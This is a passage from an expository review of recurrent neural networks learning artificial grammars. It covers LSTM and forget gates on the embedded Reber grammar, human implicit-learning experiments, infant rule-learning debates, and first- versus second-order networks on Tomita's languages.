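where w is a weight and σ′(v) is the slope of the sigmoid function at the unit's current total input. The slope never exceeds 1/4, so the error shrinks at every step if the weights are smaller than 4. With weights of 1, at most 1/4,096 of it is left after six steps. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Very large weights don't solve it, because they push the units towards 0 or 1, where the slope falls faster than the weights grow. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, since it strengthens the short-range signals just as much as the long-range ones.

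The same factors determine how quickly two hidden states become alike as the network reads the same letters. So if the first letter's effect on the hidden state fades quickly, little of the error signal gets back to that letter.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM) network replaces ordinary hidden units with memory cells. Each cell has an internal state s, which it updates by addition:

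sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · g(new input)

cell output = oₜ · h(sₜ)

The functions g and h keep values within a fixed range. The input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ take values between 0 and 1, and the network learns when to open and close them. When the input gate is 0, the state does not change. The derivative of sₜ with respect to sₜ₋₁ is 1, so an error signal inside the cell can travel back any number of steps without shrinking.

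For the embedded Reber grammar, a cell can store the first T or P and keep its output gate closed until the end. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not achieve fast learning without output gates. They reasoned that storing the letter should not disturb the parts of the network that predict the ordinary Reber letters, which are easier to learn.

### The 1997 comparison

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained LSTM networks on 256 random strings and tested them on 256 others. They used three pairs of training and test sets and ran ten trials on each. A trial succeeded only if the network gave its highest outputs to the legal next symbols at every step of every string, in both sets. They took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers: Smith and Zipser (1989) for real-time recurrent learning, Cleeremans and colleagues for Elman's procedure, and Fahlman for his growing network, recurrent cascade-correlation.

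| Method | Hidden units | Weights | Learning rate | Successful trials | Training strings until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 3 | about 170 | 0.05 | "some fraction" | 173,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 12 | about 494 | 0.1 | "some fraction" | 25,000 |
| Elman's procedure | 15 | about 435 | – | 0% | none after more than 200,000 |
| Recurrent cascade-correlation | 7–9 | about 119–198 | – | 50% | 182,000 |
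| LSTM | 4 blocks of 1 cell | 264 | 0.1 | 100% | 39,740 |
| LSTM | 3 blocks of 2 cells | 276 | 0.1 | 100% | 21,730 |
| LSTM | 3 blocks of 2 cells | 276 | 0.2 | 97% | 14,060 |
| LSTM | 4 blocks of 1 cell | 264 | 0.5 | 97% | 9,500 |
| LSTM | 3 blocks of 2 cells | 276 | 0.5 | 100% | 8,440 |

LSTM's reliability is the clearest result, since it failed in only two of 150 trials. Its advantage in speed is less certain. The slowest LSTM setting needed more strings than the successful trials of the larger network trained with real-time recurrent learning, although Smith and Zipser had made their task easier by including more short strings. The rows for the older methods come from different laboratories with different training sets, so small differences between them mean little.

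The 0% for Elman's procedure refers to the equal version of 1989. The 75% from 1991 would still have counted as a failure, because a single wrong letter was enough to fail a trial. The 100% came from biased training strings.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote that the embedded Reber grammar is not a long time lag problem. They included it because it was a popular benchmark and they wanted at least one task on which the older methods did not fail completely. They give the shortest lag as nine steps, but nine is the length of the shortest strings, such as BTBTXSETE, in which the matching letters are six steps apart. Long gaps are rare. If each arrow has a probability of 0.5, more than half of the inner strings have five letters or fewer, and under one in 200 has more than twenty. A network can learn from the short strings that the first letter matters and then apply this to longer ones.

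The difference between the methods was much larger in an experiment without short strings. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained networks on two sequences that were identical except for their first and last symbols, which matched within each sequence. With a delay of four steps, real-time recurrent learning succeeded in up to 78% of trials. With ten steps, it never succeeded, even after five million sequences. LSTM succeeded every time with a delay of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences. In a related task, it learned to handle delays of at least 1,000 steps.

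LSTMs do not outperform simple recurrent networks on every long dependency, however. Avcu and colleagues trained both on languages that forbid certain letters from occurring in a certain order, no matter how far apart they are. The simple networks performed about as well as the LSTMs on most of these languages, and better on the most complex one.

### Strings without a break

In all these experiments, the experimenter reset the network before each new string. In the continual version of the task, the strings arrive in an unbroken stream without resets. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, pointed out that the original LSTM cell can only add to its state, so the state may grow without limit in such a stream. If it does, the function h stays near the end of its range, and storing a new T or P hardly changes the cell's output.

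They added a forget gate fₜ, another learned unit with a value between 0 and 1:

sₜ = fₜ · sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · g(new input)

When fₜ is near 1, the cell keeps its state, and when fₜ is near 0, the cell is cleared. The error signal passing back through the cell is now multiplied by fₜ at each step, so it survives for as long as the network keeps the memory. The network has to learn when to clear the cell, and it cannot rely on the symbol B alone. One B begins the whole string, but another comes directly after the first T or P, and clearing the cell there would erase the letter the network has just stored.

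In a recent reimplementation, the software project cybertronai trained networks with and without the forget gate on the same continual stream. The network without the gate predicted the matching letter about 50% of the time, which is chance, while the network with the gate was right every time.

### Does the task still separate architectures?

The ordinary embedded grammar is now a quick check that a program works. In cybertronai's *embedded-reber*, a 1997-style LSTM with eight cells learned it in all ten runs, after an average of 4,800 strings, and one run took 2.5 seconds on a laptop. The project used Adam, a newer method of adjusting the weights, which probably accounts for some of the improvement over the 1997 figures. The last letter contributes little to an overall score. In that run, after about 3,000 strings, 99% of the network's predictions were legal symbols, even though it still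 predicted the matching letter no better than chance.

A high score does not necessarily show that a network has learned to carry the first letter across a gap. *Learning distant cause and effect using only local and immediate credit assignment* (2019) reports over 99% accuracy for a network trained without sending error signals back over long distances. The paper suggests that the network may have memorised the common strings, since a sample of 5,000 contained only 601 different ones. This is plausible, because a few dozen short inner strings account for most of what the grammar generates.

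*Learning Longer-term Dependencies via Grouped Distributor Unit* (2019) lengthens the gap between the matching letters by placing several Reber strings in a row between them. It also scores the matching letter separately from all the others, so that good short-term predictions can't obscure a failure of long-term memory.

More recent work has moved to much larger grammars. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) tests a Transformer, which can look back at all earlier symbols, and six recurrent networks with fixed-size memory. It builds on *SymSeqBench* (2025), a framework for generating strings from artificial grammars of measured complexity. The measure is topological entropy, the logarithm of the rate at which the number of possible strings grows with length. The main grammar in the 2026 study has a value of 2.77, while Reber's has a value of about 0.38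 if calculated with natural logarithms. Embedding Reber's grammar does not change this value, because the two possible outer letters double the number of strings without affecting the rate of growth. The measure therefore does not reflect the difficulty added by making the last letter depend on the first.

In tests by Bouhadjar and colleagues, each symbol could stand for any of several hidden states of the grammar, and the network had to use the context to identify the right one. Even with the large grammar, five of the seven architectures scored between 86% and 92% at their largest size. The researchers concluded that this task does not distinguish between modern recurrent models. When they inserted symbols that the grammar did not allow at that point, the same five scored between 57% and 67%, which is only a slightly wider spread, and the results for two of the five varied by seven or eight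 points between runs.

Longer gaps had a clearer effect. The training sequences had up to ten noise symbols between the meaningful ones, and the test sequences had up to 100. The Transformer had been the most accurate with gaps of ten, but its accuracy fell almost to chance with the longer gaps. Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaProduct, recurrent networks that can clear their memory quickly and mix its components at each update, kept more of their accuracy than the others.

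## Do networks learn Reber's grammar as people do?

People learned Reber's letter strings in the laboratory two decades before anyone trained a network on them, but they do not learn them very well. A network that predicts the strings perfectly is therefore not necessarily a good model of human learning, because a good model would also make the mistakes that people make.

### Reber's experiments of 1967

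According to *Implicit Learning*, a history by Paul J. Reber, Batterink and colleagues, Arthur Reber began this work as a graduate student in the early 1960s. Noam Chomsky and George Miller were then describing language with formal grammars, which looked too complicated for a child to learn. Arthur Reber wanted a small laboratory version of the problem.

In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), Reber asked people to memorise small sets of strings, each six to eight letters long. Some people received grammatical strings and others random ones. Both groups found the first sets about equally hard, but the people with grammatical strings soon made far fewer errors. In another experiment, people memorised 20 grammatical strings without knowing that the strings followed a rule. Reber then told them that a rule existed and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical.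 They got 79% right, where guessing would give 50%. Later experiments usually found lower scores. *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) puts typical accuracy at about 65%.

The 1967 diagram had the same arrangement of nodes and arrows as the one later used for networks, but different letters on the arrows. For example, TPTXVS in the 1967 version follows the same path as TSXXVV in the network version.

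Reber's participants could not state the rules they seemed to be following. He called the process implicit learning and concluded that they had abstracted the structure of the grammar without being aware of it. Critics disputed both the abstraction and the lack of awareness.

### Rules, remembered strings or letter pairs

Lee Brooks proposed in 1978 that people store whole training strings and accept a new string if it resembles one of them. This explains some of the data, but mainly when people have studied a few strings intensively. Don Dulany and colleagues suggested in 1984 that people instead pick up many small, imperfect rules about parts of strings. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), Perruchet and Pacteau tested the simplest version of this idea, that people mostly learn which letters may occur next to each other.

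Their grammar used the letters M, R, T, V and X. In the first experiment, 59 students studied 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes. Some were told to memorise the strings and others to look for rules. Another 30 students studied only a list of 51 separate letter pairs, which occurred in roughly the same proportions as in the strings. Everyone then judged the same 50 new strings, twice each.

| Studied | Correct, all 100 judgements | Correct, leaving out strings with an illegal first letter |
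|---|---|---|
| Whole strings | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Letter pairs only | 57.2% | 61.0% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because a list of pairs doesn't show which letters can begin a string. On these 84 judgements, the students who had seen only pairs did as well as the others.

But the experimenters had told the pair group to look for new combinations of letters. The result therefore shows that knowledge of pairs is enough to produce a normal score, but not whether people who study whole strings rely on it. The second experiment is better evidence on this because all the participants studied whole strings. 56 people studied grammatical strings, and a control group of 61 studied scrambled ones. Half of the ungrammatical test strings contained an illegal pair. The others contained only legal pairs, with one in the wrong place. For example, VR and RX both occur in the grammatical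 string MVRXM, but VRX is ungrammatical because VR cannot come at the start.

Perruchet and Pacteau scored each person by subtracting the percentage of grammatical strings wrongly rejected from the percentage of ungrammatical strings rightly rejected. The average was 19.6 for strings with illegal pairs and 7.0 for strings with misplaced pairs. On a test with equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical strings, these scores would correspond to about 60% and 53.5% correct. The control group scored close to zero on both. People who studied whole strings had learned little about where a pair belongs, and most of what they did learn seemed to concern the first pair in the string.

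Reber's counterargument came from an anagram experiment that he and Selma Lewis reported in 1977. When people rearranged scrambled strings, the frequencies of the letter pairs they produced correlated at 0.72 with those in the whole grammar, but at only 0.04 with those in the strings they had studied. Reber took this as a sign of deep knowledge of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau replied that the studied strings had been chosen so that pair frequencies hardly varied, which makes a high correlation hard to get. The letters supplied in the anagrams also pushed people towards the frequencies of the whole grammar. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, then reproduced the pattern with people who had studied only letter pairs.

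With this kind of grammar, the contrast between rules and fragments is partly artificial. In *Artificial Grammar Learning and Neural Networks*, Petersson, Grenholm and Forkstam (2005) proved that a list of 48 three-symbol fragments, with # marking the ends of strings, is enough to recognise every string of a Reber grammar with the same five letters. Similarly, a table of letter pairs is enough to predict the network version. The paper's calculations also help explain why pairs predict the next symbol so well. Uncertainty about that symbol is 2.46 bits if one knows only how common each symbol is, 1.54 bits given the last symbol, and 1.00 bit given the last two. Earlier symbols add nothing. The last symbol alone therefore provides about 63% of the information that context can give.

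### Is the knowledge unconscious?

If people know letter pairs, asking them to state the grammar's rules is the wrong test of awareness. In a third experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau asked 58 students who had studied the strings to rate all 25 possible pairs on a six-point scale, from certainly absent to certainly present. Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. The researchers then simulated the judgements of someone who rejects any string containing an unrecognised pair. The simulated score was 18.9, against 17.2 for the people in the first experiment. The ratings and the judgements came from different people, so the match is between group averages and does not establish that individuals used the pairs they recognised.

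Reber replied in 1990, and Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) answered his main objections in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*. Reber argued that unconscious processes evolved earlier and survive brain injury better than conscious ones. They agreed, but saw no reason to infer that abstraction in particular can be unconscious. He also objected that printing all the strings together in a booklet encourages people to test hypotheses. They pointed out that Reber had used the same format, and that Dulany's group had found no difference between showing strings together and one at a time. Finally, he objected that the simulation's cut-off between recognised and unrecognised pairs had been chosen to fit the data. The cut-off did fit the proportion of strings that people rejected, but not how accurately they rejected them. By their account, Reber did not dispute the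 experimental findings.

Evidence from amnesia supports Reber's claim that the knowledge is unconscious more than his claim that it is abstract. Knowlton and Squire (1996) found that patients with severe memory loss classified strings as well as healthy people did, although they were poor at recalling fragments of the training strings. The patients' judgements were still influenced by how often a test string's fragments had appeared in training. People can apparently use knowledge of fragments without being able to recall them, so the knowledge can be both simple and largely unconscious.

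### Networks that imitate human learners

A simple recurrent network is a natural candidate for modeling this kind of learning because it stores no explicit rules and learns to use context gradually. Cleeremans and McClelland compared its progress with people's in *Learning the Structure of Event Sequences* (1991). Their participants pressed one of six keys as a signal appeared at one of six positions on a screen. Unknown to them, a finite-state grammar determined the order of the positions, except that a random position replaced the grammatical one on 15% of trials. People who had learned the sequence should respond faster to positions that the grammar allowed.

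Over some 60,000 trials, people's reaction times came to depend on more and more of the preceding sequence, up to about three elements. In a second experiment, irrelevant elements separated the ones that depended on each other, and people had difficulty with longer gaps. Elman's network showed the same gradual growth of context, and it has similar trouble with gaps in the embedded Reber grammar. This is probably the closest match between the network and human learning of artificial grammars, partly because the network and the people received about the same amount of practice.

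The ordinary network did not account for short-lived effects of recent trials, such as faster responses to a signal that had appeared a moment before, so Cleeremans and McClelland added two mechanisms. Traces of recent responses lingered in the output units, and each connection had a second weight that changed quickly and then decayed. Both are plausible, but they concern how people prepare responses and have little to do with the grammar.

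Results from Reber's own task, judging whole strings, give less support to recurrent networks in particular. In *Connectionist and Memory-Array Models of Artificial Grammar Learning* (1992), Zoltan Dienes tested which models could predict both how accurately people classify strings and which strings they find hardest. Some of his models stored every training string and compared new strings with the stored set, much as Brooks had proposed. Others were autoassociators, networks that take in a whole string at once and learn to reproduce it. Autoassociators trained with the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, matched people's judgments best. These networks carry no state from letter to letter, so their success is not evidence that people learn anything like the nodes of Reber's diagram.

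Longer training can also make a recurrent network too accurate to resemble human learners. Petersson and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on 127 strings, going through the set 200 times, and then tested them on new grammatical strings and ungrammatical ones with the same pair frequencies. Networks with eight hidden units gave the grammatical string a higher probability in 91% of comparisons, and those with 32 did so in 94%. People barely beat chance on similar strings with misplaced pairs. However, the networks had much more practice than a student with a booklet for ten minutes, and the two measures of accuracy differ. A network stopped early in training, when it uses little more than the last letter, would probably resemble the students better.

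The 94% also depended on the researchers feeding the network a few short grammatical strings before each test string, to return it to its starting state. Without this, the score of the largest networks fell to 73%, because an illegal letter could disturb the hidden state for several symbols and spoil the judgement of the next string. The larger networks thus recovered badly from unexpected symbols, although Cleeremans and colleagues had suggested that graded states would help a network recover from them.

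### The same grammar in new letters

Reber (1969) and Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989) gave people strings in one set of letters, then tested them on the same grammar with every letter replaced by a new one. People did better than chance, though considerably worse than with the original letters. Knowledge of particular letter pairs cannot explain the better-than-chance results, since none of the old pairs occur in the test.

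A standard simple recurrent network has no basis for transfer either. The input unit for a letter that never occurs in training always has the value 0. For a weight w that leads from such a unit x to a hidden unit,

∂E/∂w = δ · x = 0

where δ is the error signal at the hidden unit. The weight never changes, so the new letter enters the trained network through random connections. On the output side, the network has learned only that the new letter never comes next.

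Perruchet and Pacteau accepted that transfer requires some abstraction, but argued that people may do it during the test. Someone who sees DJDMJJ might recall CVCPVV from training and notice that both repeat letters in the same pattern. In the experiments of Mathews and colleagues, people began to beat chance on new letters only after several trials with feedback, as one would expect if they worked out the correspondence then. Even stored fragments can be enough, since a program that stores only the letter pairs and triples from training can score higher on transfer than people do by searching for a way to match the new letters to the old.

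Dienes, Gerry Altmann and Shi-Ji Gao built the same idea into a recurrent network in *Mapping Across Domains Without Feedback* (1999). They put an extra layer between the input and the hidden layer, so that, leaving out the constants, the network computes

eₜ = σ(A xₜ)

hₜ = σ(W eₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

The table A translates letters into an internal code e, and V turns the hidden state into predicted letters, as in the ordinary network. W and U form the core, which contains what the network has learned about order. For the test, the researchers gave the network new input and output units, replaced A and V with new random tables, and froze the core. The network then read the test strings and adjusted only the new tables to improve its predictions. If the new strings follow the old grammar, some translation of the new letters lets the frozen core predict them well; otherwise, the prediction errors stay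 larger under any translation.

The network needs no information about which strings are correct. The model also reproduced several details of human transfer, including an effect of how similar a test string is to the training strings, and a difference between training on pairs and training on longer sequences. Its main assumption is that the core stays frozen, which requires something outside the network to determine that the new symbols belong to the old grammar. Experimenters often tell adults that the grammar is the same before a transfer test.

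### Infants and the pattern ABA

Infants can learn patterns in speech without instructions. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Gary Marcus and colleagues played infants two minutes of three-syllable sequences that followed one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga ti ga", or ABB, as in "ga ti ti". They then tested the infants with sequences of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. *Artificial grammar learning by 1-year-olds leads to specific and abstract knowledge* (Gomez and Gerken, 1999) reports a similar result with a finite-state grammar. After listening to sequences from the grammar for less than two minutes, one-year-olds could distinguish it from another grammar, even when the test used new words.

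Marcus argued that the infants had learned a rule with variables, in which A can stand for any syllable, and that a simple recurrent network cannot learn one. He trained such a network on the infants' sequences, and it failed with the new syllables, for the reason given by the equation above.

Several groups answered with networks that succeeded. Altmann and Dienes used their model with the frozen core. Mark Seidenberg and Elman first trained a network to indicate whether each syllable in a long series was the same as the one before, then gave it the infants' sequences. Marcus objected that the training signal in the first stage already contained the relation the network was supposed to discover, because someone had to apply a rule about sameness to produce it. Seidenberg and Elman thought it reasonable to give a network some earlier experience, because a seven-month-old has also heard a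 lot of speech before the experiment.

Marcus's objection counts against the claim that Elman's network can do the task unaided. It counts less against networks in general, because detecting that two sounds are the same does not require the rest of the rule. The sequences also test very little beyond that ability, since an infant can tell ABB from ABA by noticing only whether the last two syllables are the same. Marcus and colleagues therefore compared ABB with AAB in another experiment, because both contain an immediate repetition. The infants again told them apart, but they still needed only to notice where the repetition came. Reber's grammar demands more, because two strings can have the same repetitions when only one of them is legal. However, the adults who transfer it to new letters do only slightly better than chance.

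## Can networks learn Tomita's languages from examples?

Second-order recurrent networks can learn Tomita's languages from labelled strings, but the short lists that Tomita published were usually not enough. Around 1990, Pollack, and separately Watrous and Kuhn, trained networks on those lists, and none of the networks they analysed learned any of languages 3 to 7. Tomita's hill-climbing program had found the right automaton for all seven languages from the same examples. The networks may have failed because of the data, the training method, their small size or unlucky starting weights.

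### Why multiply states by inputs?

In a simple recurrent network, the old hidden state and the new symbol each add something to a hidden unit's total. A second-order network multiplies them first:

hᵢ(t) = σ( Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ · hⱼ(t−1) · xₖ(t) )

Here hⱼ(t−1) is the previous value of hidden unit j, xₖ(t) is the value of input unit k, and Wᵢⱼₖ is the weight on their product. The sum covers every pairing of a hidden unit with an input unit.

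This equation has the same form as an automaton's transition table. Suppose each hidden unit stands for one state and has the value 1 when the automaton is in that state, and each input unit stands for one symbol. Only the product for the current state and symbol is then 1, so unit i receives just the weight Wᵢⱼₖ. Let that weight be 10 if the table leads from state j to state i on symbol k, and −10 otherwise. The sigmoid turns 10 into 0.99995 and −10 into 0.00005, so the unit for the correct next state switches on and the others switch off. Giles, Miller and colleagues point out in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* that one can program a chosen automaton into a network this way, and they argue that the same correspondence makes automata easy to learn.

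A first-order network, which only adds, can't copy the table so directly. Take odd parity, with one unit for the state Odd. The unit must switch on for Even with a 1 and for Odd with a 0, and stay off for Even with a 0 and for Odd with a 1. If the states contribute a(Even) and a(Odd) and the symbols contribute b(0) and b(1), the first two cases require

a(Even) + b(1) > 0 and a(Odd) + b(0) > 0

while the other two require

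a(Even) + b(0) < 0 and a(Odd) + b(1) < 0

Adding the first pair shows that the four contributions have a positive sum, and adding the second pair shows that the same sum is negative, so no weights can satisfy both pairs.

The solution is to give each arrow of the automaton its own unit, which switches on when the previous state was the arrow's starting point and the current symbol is its label. A sum can detect when both conditions hold. But this takes more units (eight instead of four for language 5) and another layer or step to combine the arrows that lead to accepting states. Giles, Sun and colleagues note in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks & Grammatical Inference* that single-layer first-order networks cannot represent some automata.

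Pollack's networks had three state units and a fourth unit for the answer, each with eight weights, for a total of 32. They had one input unit plus a constant, so in effect they applied one set of weights to the state when the input was 0 and a different set when it was 1.

### Tomita's lists

Tomita's examples for language 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, show how little information the networks received.

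| Label | Strings |
|---|---|
| Accept | the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 0010, 11100, 100100, 0100100100, 001111110100 |
| Reject | 000, 0000, 0001, 00000, 11000, 000000000, 1010010001, 11111000011, 1101010000010111 |

Of these 20 strings, 17 have ten or fewer symbols, and there are 2,047 possible strings of that length. Watrous and Kuhn counted between 15 and 22 such strings in the lists for the other languages. Languages 1 and 2 have so few valid strings that their lists include nearly all the short ones (9 of 11 and 5 of 6). For languages 3 to 7, the lists include less than 2%.

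Many rules fit a list like this. One wrong rule for language 4 rejects a string only if 000 occurs within its last eight symbols. It classifies all 20 examples correctly, but it accepts 000111111 and misclassifies 116 of the 2,047 short strings. The examples don't rule it out because only four of the nine rejected strings have a 1 anywhere after the three 0s. The other five give no evidence that a string containing 000 must be rejected whatever follows.

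Tomita's program could ignore most such rules because it started with a trap state and searched for the smallest automaton that fitted the examples. Gradient descent only reduces the error on the examples. A network's states are also continuous, so Watrous and Kuhn were not surprised that their networks needed more data than Tomita's program.

Researchers have since tried to combine the two approaches. *DeepDFA* describes a network whose activations move towards discrete values during training, until it behaves exactly like a finite automaton. On a benchmark of the Tomita languages and random automata, this method produced automata that were more accurate and closer to the right size than those extracted from an ordinary trained network.

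### Results with Tomita's lists

Pollack ran each list ten times from random weights, for up to 1,000 epochs. He counted a run as convergent if the output was above 0.6 for every string to accept and below 0.4 for every string to reject. (His text also mentions a limit of 100 cycles, but the average times he reports are mostly longer than that.)

Watrous and Kuhn used the same 32-weight model with five random starts per language. They computed the complete gradient, whereas Pollack went back only a single step. They trained with BFGS, an optimisation method that also estimates how the gradient changes. They tested each network on all 2,047 short strings. An output above 0.9 counted as acceptance, one below 0.1 as rejection, and anything in between as undecided.

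| Language | Pollack: convergent runs | Pollack: average epochs | Watrous and Kuhn: perfect networks | Watrous and Kuhn: best score | Score for always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 54 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 787 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 70% | 213 | 0 of 5 | 78.3% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 251 | 0 of 5 | 60.9% | 53.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 637 | 0 of 5 | 66.8% | 66.6% |
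| 6 | 0% | – | 0 of 5 | 46.2% | 66.6% |
| 7 | 50% | 595 | 0 of 5 | 55.7% | 72.6% |

Pollack's percentages measure only whether a network fitted the training strings. When he examined one trained network per language, none had learned the intended minimal automaton. The network for language 1 accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s, although it should reject any string containing a 0. No string in Tomita's list has more than six 1s after a 0, so training never required the network to remember a 0 for longer than that.

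Language 2 caused similar trouble. In Pollack's first attempt, the network kept accepting 110101010, which breaks the rule at its second symbol and then alternates correctly for seven more. The network converged after he added 110 and 11010 to the rejected strings, although he had chosen published data to avoid such adjustments. In an earlier attempt, the network also converged for language 6 after several restarts and thousands of epochs, so the 0% in the table partly reflects the limit of 1,000 epochs.

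For language 5, Watrous and Kuhn's best network did no better than a program that rejects every string (last column). For languages 6 and 7, all their networks did worse than that program, though the comparison is a little harsh because undecided answers counted against the networks. Two networks for language 6 were undecided about every string but one.

In contrast, the perfect networks for languages 1 and 2 had clearly learned more than the list. One network for language 1 accepted a string of 100 1s and rejected strings of 99 1s with a 0 at either end, so it had learned the trap state that Pollack's network lacked. Both perfect networks for language 2 accepted 100 alternating symbols and rejected the string when the experimenters changed its first or last 0 to a 1. However, the other perfect network for language 1 made no errors on strings up to length 15 but failed on the string of 100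 1s, because its hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth 1.

### Did the data, the gradient or the network fail?

A network that fits its training strings but gets the language wrong has learned some other rule, and better optimisation on the same strings would not help. If a network cannot fit the strings at all, the cause is its size, its starting weights or the training procedure. Watrous and Kuhn's figures for languages 3 to 7 show both kinds of failure. Of the 25 networks, seven reached a mean squared error below 0.001, low enough for every training string to be on the correct side of 0.5, yet they scored only between 46% and 78% on the short strings. The other 18 all had errors more than ten times the highest of those seven. Insufficient data is therefore enough to explain seven of the failures, but the other 18 networks had not fitted the data they had.

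None of the five networks with three state units got the error on language 5 below 0.02. Watrous and Kuhn believed that three units were enough to compute the language, but perhaps barely, so success would depend on the starting weights. They then trained five networks with 11 state units and 288 weights on the same list of strings. Four got the error below 0.001, and the fifth reached 0.007. None learned the language, and their scores ranged from 39% to 63%. The extra units had removed the difficulty of fitting the list, but the list still did not determine the language. However, a larger network also has more ways to fit 20 strings, and Watrous and Kuhn did not try the 11-unit networks with more data.

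The effect of the gradient is harder to isolate. Pollack's truncated gradient could not directly train a network to remember a violation from seven steps earlier. This fits the results for language 2, where only 20% of his runs converged but four of Watrous and Kuhn's five networks got below an error of 0.001. Yet on languages 4 and 5, Pollack's networks fitted the examples more often than Watrous and Kuhn's, which used the complete gradient. His looser criterion may account for some of this. Watrous and Kuhn had also changed the optimisation method and added two end markers to each string, which gave the network two extra steps to work out its answer.

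Random guessing, which uses no gradient, gives better evidence that training can miss solutions a network is able to represent. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, drew random weights between −100 and 100 until a network classified 100 training strings correctly. With one hidden unit, this took an average of 182 guesses for language 1. The averages were 1,511 for language 2 with three hidden units and 13,833 for language 4 with two. The strings were 500 to 600 symbols long, and the networks classified at least 99% of new strings of that length correctly. Networks with very few units can therefore recognise these languages over long strings, and suitable weights are not especially rare.

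The range of the weights probably matters. With weights as large as 100, most units are almost fully on or off, which helps them hold a state for hundreds of steps. Pollack started from weights between −0.5 and 0.5, and a network with weights that small tends to lose information about its early inputs. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that success depends on the range, and that gradient descent also gives reasonable results with their architectures if the training strings are very short. They did not try random guessing on languages 3, 5, 6 and 7.

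### More strings, in a better order

Watrous and Kuhn directly tested the effect of the training data on language 4. They retrained the same five networks from the same starting weights, including each of the 2,047 short strings in the training set with a probability of 0.1, which gives about 205 strings.

| Network | Score after Tomita's list | Score after the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.7% | 100% |
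| 2 | 20.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 92.1% |

The first network also made no errors on any string up to length 15. Networks 2 and 5 had failed to fit even Tomita's 20 strings, so their starting weights had looked hopeless. Training from the same weights on ten times as many strings led to good solutions. The extra data therefore seems to have helped the search for good weights as well as narrowing down the rule.

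The weakness of a random sample is that it can miss short strings, because half of all binary strings up to length 10 have exactly ten symbols and only 15 have three or fewer. Network 2 wrongly accepted 000 and 1000, which were not in its training data, but made no mistakes on longer strings. Tomita's list does include 000.

Giles and his colleagues at NEC and the University of Maryland began with the short strings instead. In their 1990 experiment on language 5, which they called dual parity, the first training set had 30 strings of up to four symbols, probably all of them, since there are exactly 30 non-empty strings that short. They then added all the strings up to length 10 that the network got wrong, about 30 more. Second-order networks with three to five state units learned to classify every string up to length 20 correctly, usually within about 500 epochs. All ten of Watrous and Kuhn's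 networks had failed to learn this language.

About 60 strings were enough here, but the experimenters used more information than that total suggests. To find the 30 hard strings, they had to know the right answer for all the others up to length 10. Tomita's lists did not include a second round of strings chosen this way.

The group later made the procedure more systematic. As Giles and colleagues describe it, the network first trains on a small set of strings and updates its weights after each one. When it has learned the set, or after 1,000 epochs, it receives ten more strings that it misclassifies, and the cycle repeats up to about 20 times. They added only a few hard strings at a time because a large batch might push the weights towards a poor solution that fitted those strings. They also found that training was much faster and converged more often when the strings came in alphabetical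 order, shortest first, than in random order, but they give no figures for this comparison.

Training on every string up to some length also helps because the training set then contains every beginning of those strings, each with its own label. The network learns the correct answer after 1, 10 and 101, instead of only after the last symbol of a long string. Giles and colleagues point out that this makes classification equivalent to prediction, which is normally the easier task.

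*Second-order recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference* (Giles, Chen and colleagues, 1992) reports that training usually converged after about a hundred epochs and that many of the networks classified long new strings correctly. The method also worked on a randomly generated ten-state automaton, twice the size of the largest Tomita automaton. The experimenters ran two networks with ten state units and two with six on the first 1,000 strings. Three of the four converged, and these usually misclassified fewer than 1% of the 65,535 strings up to length 15. However, the pool of labelled strings was about 50 times the size of one of Tomita's lists.

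### Do first-order networks do worse?

In their preliminary comparison, Giles and colleagues found that first-order networks converged less often and more slowly than second-order ones. They extracted the same automata from those that did converge.

In *An experimental comparison of recurrent neural networks*, Horne and Giles later ran each of ten architectures 100 times on a random six-state automaton. They split the 254 strings of one to seven symbols into equal training and test sets and allowed up to 1,000 epochs of training. The networks in this table had between 48 and 55 weights.

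| Architecture | Runs that learned the training set perfectly | Average error on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, single layer | 0% | 26.5% |
| Elman's network | 27% | 12.7% |
| Second-order, products only | 60% | 6.2% |
| Second-order, products and single terms | 46% | 5.7% |

Elman's network is also first-order, but its output layer can combine several hidden units that represent the same automaton state. This may be why it did much better than the single-layer network. With six state units instead of five, the products-only network learned the training set in 79% of runs.

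The advantage disappeared on a 64-state machine whose output depends on the current input and on the input and output three steps earlier. The single-layer first-order network had an average test error of 16%, while both second-order networks had about 26%. Horne and Giles concluded that products help at least with small finite-state machines. They also found that many of the architectures could represent solutions that gradient descent failed to find.

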